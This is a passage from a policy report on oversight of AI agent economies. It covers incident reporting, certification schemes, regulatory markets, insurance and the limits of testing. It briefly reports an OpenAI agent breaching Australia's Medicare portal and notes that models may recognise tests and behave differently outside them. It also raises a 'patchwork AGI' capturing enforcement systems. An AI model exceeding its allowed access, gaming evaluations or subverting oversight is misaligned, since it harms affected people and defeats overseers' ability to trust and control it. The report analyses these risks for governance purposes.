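Reporting after an incident matters as much, because an agent that was safe on entry may not stay safe. The last three of the ten October practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. The agencies also want companies to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them. But Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

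When reporting is voluntary, governments can find out about an agent's breach months late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to a November report in Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

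The October practices came too late for this case, and because they are voluntary, they would not have compelled OpenAI to tell anyone. A binding duty could set a deadline. European data-protection law, for example, generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator after it learns of a personal-data breach. Under a similar rule for agents, Australian officials could have checked the portal and closed the hole within days of OpenAI discovering the breach. A market operator that was also notified could have suspended the agent and warned the owners of similar agents.

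But the deadline in such a rule would start when the company notices the incident, so the rule wouldn't limit how long an incident goes unnoticed. That depends on how well the company monitors its agents. The rule would also need a severity threshold. The October practices let each organisation set its own severity criteria, and the agencies list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, a company can decide that an incident was too small to report.

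When agents come from several companies, it may not be clear who has to report. In the financial-report case, if companies had to report only the faults they found in their own agents, there might be no report. The operator has the messages from all the agents, so it is better placed to open an investigation and require each owner to hand over its records.

| Requirement | Most advanced document | Status in December 2026 | What is missing, especially for groups |
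|---|---|---|---|
| Identity tied to a legal owner | NIST's concept paper, with the later posts | Draft; the posts are advice | Outside agents from untrusted sources; a shared directory of verified owners |
| Delegated authority | The IETF's Transaction Tokens | Still in development in August | An agreed method for long chains; running totals across several companies' agents |
| Consent to payments | Visa's agent payment protocol; FIDO's work on consent | Visa's is in commercial use; FIDO's is in progress | Proof that the customer understood; a common check on purchases from several sellers |
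| Resistance to manipulation | NIST's plans for security evaluations | Voluntary programme | A pass mark; tests in which one agent tries to manipulate another |
| Shutdown and containment | NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | Voluntary | Time limits and failure rates; a way to stop work already delegated to other companies |
| Disclosure and incident reports | NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | Voluntary | A deadline and a common severity scale; a rule for harm that no single owner can see |

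## How compliance could be certified

A market operator can rely on these requirements only if somebody checks that agents meet them. Tomašev and colleagues propose certifying agents that meet common standards, then re-examining them periodically as tests improve and, if necessary, after the market fixes a newly discovered weakness.

The paper calls the certificates "formally verifiable", which could mean either that anyone can confirm who issued them or that there is a mathematical proof that the agent resists attack. Confirming the issuer is easy, because the certifier can sign the certificate. A proof would be far more valuable, but the schemes now in use rely on audits and tests.

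### Why a certificate should raise the price

Certificates could counter the adverse selection that lets careless agents undercut careful ones. In the economist George Akerlof's 1970 example, buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling.

Suppose a careful agent spends $13 on each financial report and a careless one spends $7 (all the figures are invented). Buyers value the careful agent's report at $15 and the careless agent's at $9. If half the agents are careful and buyers cannot tell which, a report is worth $12 to them on average. At that price, owners of careful agents would lose $1 on every sale, so they leave the market, and buyers then pay no more than $9. With a reliable certificate, those owners could charge up to $15 and stay. This is why Tomašev and colleagues want certificates to command a price premium.

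Careless owners would like to charge $15 too. If a share $q$ of certified agents is careless, a certified report is worth $15 - 6q$, and careful owners stay only while

$$15 - 6q \ge 13$$

So the scheme fails once more than a third of certified agents are careless. If certification adds $1 to the cost of a careful report, the limit falls to a sixth. Real buyers would also struggle to work out the right premium because, as the DeepMind group concedes, it is not always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance.

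### Three schemes compared

| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | How often | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's system for managing AI | A certification body that the company hires | Normally every year, with a full renewal every three | The certificate |
| AIUC-1 | An agent and the controls around it | An auditor that the company chooses; AIUC runs the technical tests | Controls yearly, tests at least quarterly | The certificate, and access to the insurance tied to it |
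| EU AI Act, internal control | A high-risk AI system | The system's own provider | Before sale and after a substantial modification | Fines or removal from the market |
| EU AI Act, notified body | The provider's quality system and technical documents | An independent body designated by a national authority | As above, with surveillance in between; certificates last up to four or five years | The certificate, as well as the penalties above |

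ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers the policies, responsibilities and risk reviews a company uses to control its AI work. It applies to the organisation rather than to individual agents, so C's owner could have an excellent procedure for investigating errors while C kept confusing thousands with millions. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* makes the same criticism, that the ISO/IEC 42001 audit cannot show whether an agent behaves safely when somebody puts it under pressure.

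AIUC-1 is closer to what the DeepMind group wants. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's sales listing, the standard has 51 requirements covering security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. Sensiba, an audit firm that offers the certification, says an auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

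Accreditation of auditors has also started. According to *AIUC-1* (2026), a reference page on the standard, the US accreditation body ANAB recognised the audit firm Schellman for AIUC-1 in February 2026. ANAB had already recognised Schellman for ISO/IEC 42001.

AIUC-1's weakness is its incentives. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, as the security specialist Zeltser points out. The company being certified picks its auditor and can choose which tools and data flows the certificate covers. If C's owner left out the document parser, the certificate would provide no evidence about the part that reads the filings.

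### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act is law, but it requires less independent checking than its reputation suggests. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classified as "high-risk". It may be part of a product that already needs outside assessment, such as a medical device, or its intended use may be listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment, education and law enforcement.

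For most uses on that list, the provider assesses itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires assessment by a notified body only for biometric systems, such as those for face recognition, and even their providers may choose self-assessment if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. These are European standards written at the Commission's request, and a system that conforms to one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Under self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality system and technical documents, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. This is conformity assessment but not certification. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses if self-assessment works badly.

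The European Commission's *Article 44* lets a notified body suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate it has issued if the system no longer meets the requirements.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in standards and in national arrangements for conformity assessment.

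The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records the delay. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. Both bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard arrived in October 2026, with the rest still in development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management, so this standard, too, is about the organisation.

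The financial-report service would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because analysing a company is not a listed use. Deciding whether a person should get a loan is listed, so if the four agents did that, the draft guidelines would call for their provider to assess the whole arrangement, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. Enzai, which sells compliance software, interprets the guidelines to mean that an agent and the agents it directs towards a high-risk decision form a single high-risk system. This combined system is the right unit to assess for the DeepMind group's concern, but neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor AIUC-1 uses it.

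It is harder to apply when the agents have different owners. The amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on what information and technical access they will give. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt. A's owner could sign such an agreement with C's owner in advance, but could not easily do so with the owner of an agent that A finds through A2A halfway through a job.

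### How a regulatory market would work

The DeepMind group's preferred way to enforce standards comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They outlined regulatory markets in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Applied to agents, it would go roughly like this:

1. A government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious errors in automated financial reports.
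2. Private regulators apply for licences and have to satisfy the government that their methods will achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires every company that builds or uses such agents to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. Each regulator designs its own rules and tests, checks its clients, and competes with other regulators on price and method.
5. The government monitors the results and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

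Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will draw money and talent into regulation, so that its methods improve as fast as AI does, but they don't expect regulatory markets to work in all circumstances. They distinguish these markets from self-regulation because the government chooses the outcomes. By that criterion, AIUC-1 is not a regulatory market, since no government set its goals or licensed AIUC.

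One objection is that C's owner will choose the most lenient regulator it can find. Zeltser describes a similar pressure in security audits of software companies, where audit firms compete for repeat business and promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened the audits' credibility. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year field experiment there in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central pool and subject to spot checks. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

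In a regulatory market, the threat of losing its licence deters a regulator from being lenient only if the government can see the leniency and is willing to act on it. Officials might hesitate to revoke the licence of a regulator that had certified a third of all agents, because the agents' owners would immediately be left without valid certificates. The government would also need to measure the outcome it set. It can count errors in financial reports every month, but if the harm is a runaway network of agents, there may be nothing to measure until it is too late. Regulatory markets are therefore much better suited to preventing frequent, visible harms than to preventing the emergence of a patchwork AGI.

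Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled the regulators' incentives in *Both eyes open* (2023), using evolutionary game theory, in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common. They compared two ways for a government to reward private regulators. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant" incentive pays the regulator unless it has failed to detect unsafe behaviour.

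Bounties destabilise the market, though they sound tougher than vigilant incentives. If regulators are good at detection, companies behave safely and regulators stop earning bounties. Regulators then have little reason to keep investing in detection, and recklessness becomes profitable again. Vigilant incentives preserve the deterrent because they keep paying regulators whose clients behave well.

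In Bova and colleagues' model, the main measure of a healthy market is how likely regulators are to catch unsafe behaviour. A simpler calculation shows why this matters: if skipping safety work saves a company $1 million and getting caught costs it $5 million, a company that cares only about money will do the work if the chance of detection is above 20 per cent. Bova and colleagues also find that, unless the possible harm to outsiders is large, rewards should not be too generous, because that leads to overregulation.

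In their model, regulatory markets balance safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation does when the risks are uncertain. But the vigilant incentive depends on a government that can discover what the private regulators missed. In an agent economy, the government must also determine which regulator missed the problem. If four regulators each checked one agent in the financial-report service and the report was wrong, each could blame another.

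EU law now contains a partial remedy for regulator shopping. A provider that needs a notified body can normally choose any of them. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office takes charge of outside assessment for some systems, including certain ones built by the same company as the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can withdraw it immediately if the body performs badly. The provider still pays for the assessment. The rule is narrow because few of these systems need outside assessment, but a market operator could copy it by assigning examiners to agents at random.

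### State certification, liability and insurance

A government could also certify agents itself. It wouldn't have to compete for customers, so it would have less reason to be lenient, and it could compel C's owner to hand over code and logs. But it would have to outbid AI companies for examiners who understand the newest models. The European delays are ambiguous evidence against state control, though often cited as such, because some came from CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations, and others from national governments, which were late with the assessment framework.

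At the other extreme, a government could stay out of certification, make owners pay for the harm their agents cause, and let insurers decide whom to cover. Fortune (2025) reported historical precedents for this when AIUC launched. Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual insurer in response to house fires, the testing company UL grew out of the insurance industry, and car insurers built crash-test standards. An insurer that pays for accidents has a financial reason to find out which agents are dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues would let insurers refuse to cover agents without adequate controls, which would keep those agents out of the market. Their source for linking premiums to an agent's role is work by Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the idea.

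Insurance depends on a working system of liability. When a chain of agents causes harm, there may be no single agent responsible for the decision. The DeepMind group points to company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity without tracing the fault to an employee. But B, C and D belong to different firms, so there is no such entity to sue unless the law or the market creates one. A small owner may also be unable to pay. For high-stakes tasks, the paper therefore suggests that the agent's owner put down a deposit. If an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence, the deposit would go to the injured party or an insurance pool.

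Agents built on the same underlying model create a further problem for insurers. An insurer that covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a $1 million claim, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but in the second case the insurer could go bankrupt just when its customers need it. Insurers can respond by capping or excluding such losses, which leaves the public to bear the largest risks.

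### The risk of capture

Whoever issues and revokes certificates can shut a company out of the market. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI, might capture the central enforcement system and disable it, bypass it or use it against others. For example, a dominant company could push for tests that its own agents pass easily and its rivals' agents fail.

The paper leaves the question of how to certify compliance largely unsolved. It proposes several independent bodies with authority to investigate and intervene, so that none would be a single point of failure. But with several certifiers, owners could choose the most lenient one. Assigning certifiers at random would help with both problems, though whoever ran the assignment would then become a target for capture.

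Standards bodies are another, less visible place to exert influence. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in the development of the harmonised AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What a test can establish

Even an honest and competent certifier needs tests that support its conclusion. The earlier figure of about 3,000 clean trials for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 comes from asking how many trials in a row an agent with a failure rate of exactly $p$ would pass only 5 per cent of the time:

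$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For $p = 0.001$ this gives $n \approx 2{,}995$ trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million trials without a failure.

AIUC-1's thousands of adversarial prompts are therefore about enough to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, but only if the prompts are independent. If 3,000 prompts are minor variations on 100 attacks, they may provide little more evidence than 100 trials, which would support a limit of only about 3 per cent. The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test, and real attackers look for ones that the test left out. Recent models often identify a situation as a possible test, so an agent that behaves well in testing may not behave well in the market.

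Certificates for single agents do not add up to a certificate for a group. If each of the four agents independently fails on 1 per cent of jobs, and any failure spoils the report, the chance of a bad report is

$$1 - 0.99^4 \approx 3.9\%$$

Each agent would have to fail no more than about once in 400 jobs to bring the whole chain's failure rate down to 1 per cent. Demonstrating that takes roughly 1,200 trials per agent without a failure, instead of 300.

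If all four agents share a base model and fail on exactly the same jobs, only 1 per cent of reports are bad, compared with 3.9 per cent if they fail independently. The risk comes when an agent checking the work shares that model too. If all the failures are independent, a checker that misses 1 per cent of bad reports would leave about 0.04 per cent of all reports with undetected errors. A checker with the same blind spot as the other four would miss every bad report, leaving 1 per cent of all reports with undetected errors, about 25 times as many. A certificate that named the base model would let a buyer choose a checker built on a different one.

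A chain of agents can fail even when every agent in it works as specified. If agent C correctly reports amounts in thousands and agent D is designed to expect millions, each can pass its own examination, but the pair will fail every time. Only a test of the two together would reveal the mismatch. But 100 agents can form about 94 million ordered chains of four different agents, so examiners could test only the most common or most dangerous chains.

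Agents also change after the examination. Under AIUC-1's minimum schedule, if C's owner swaps in a new model the day after a test, that model could run for three months before the next one. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes to a learning system that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. Such planning is difficult for agents whose behaviour drifts in use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

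A stricter certifier could tie the certificate to a hash of the agent's code, instructions, tool list and model version, so that any change would void it. But C's owner would then have a reason to delay a security fix until the next examination. A workable rule might let owners make urgent repairs at once if they report the change and rerun a short set of tests within days.
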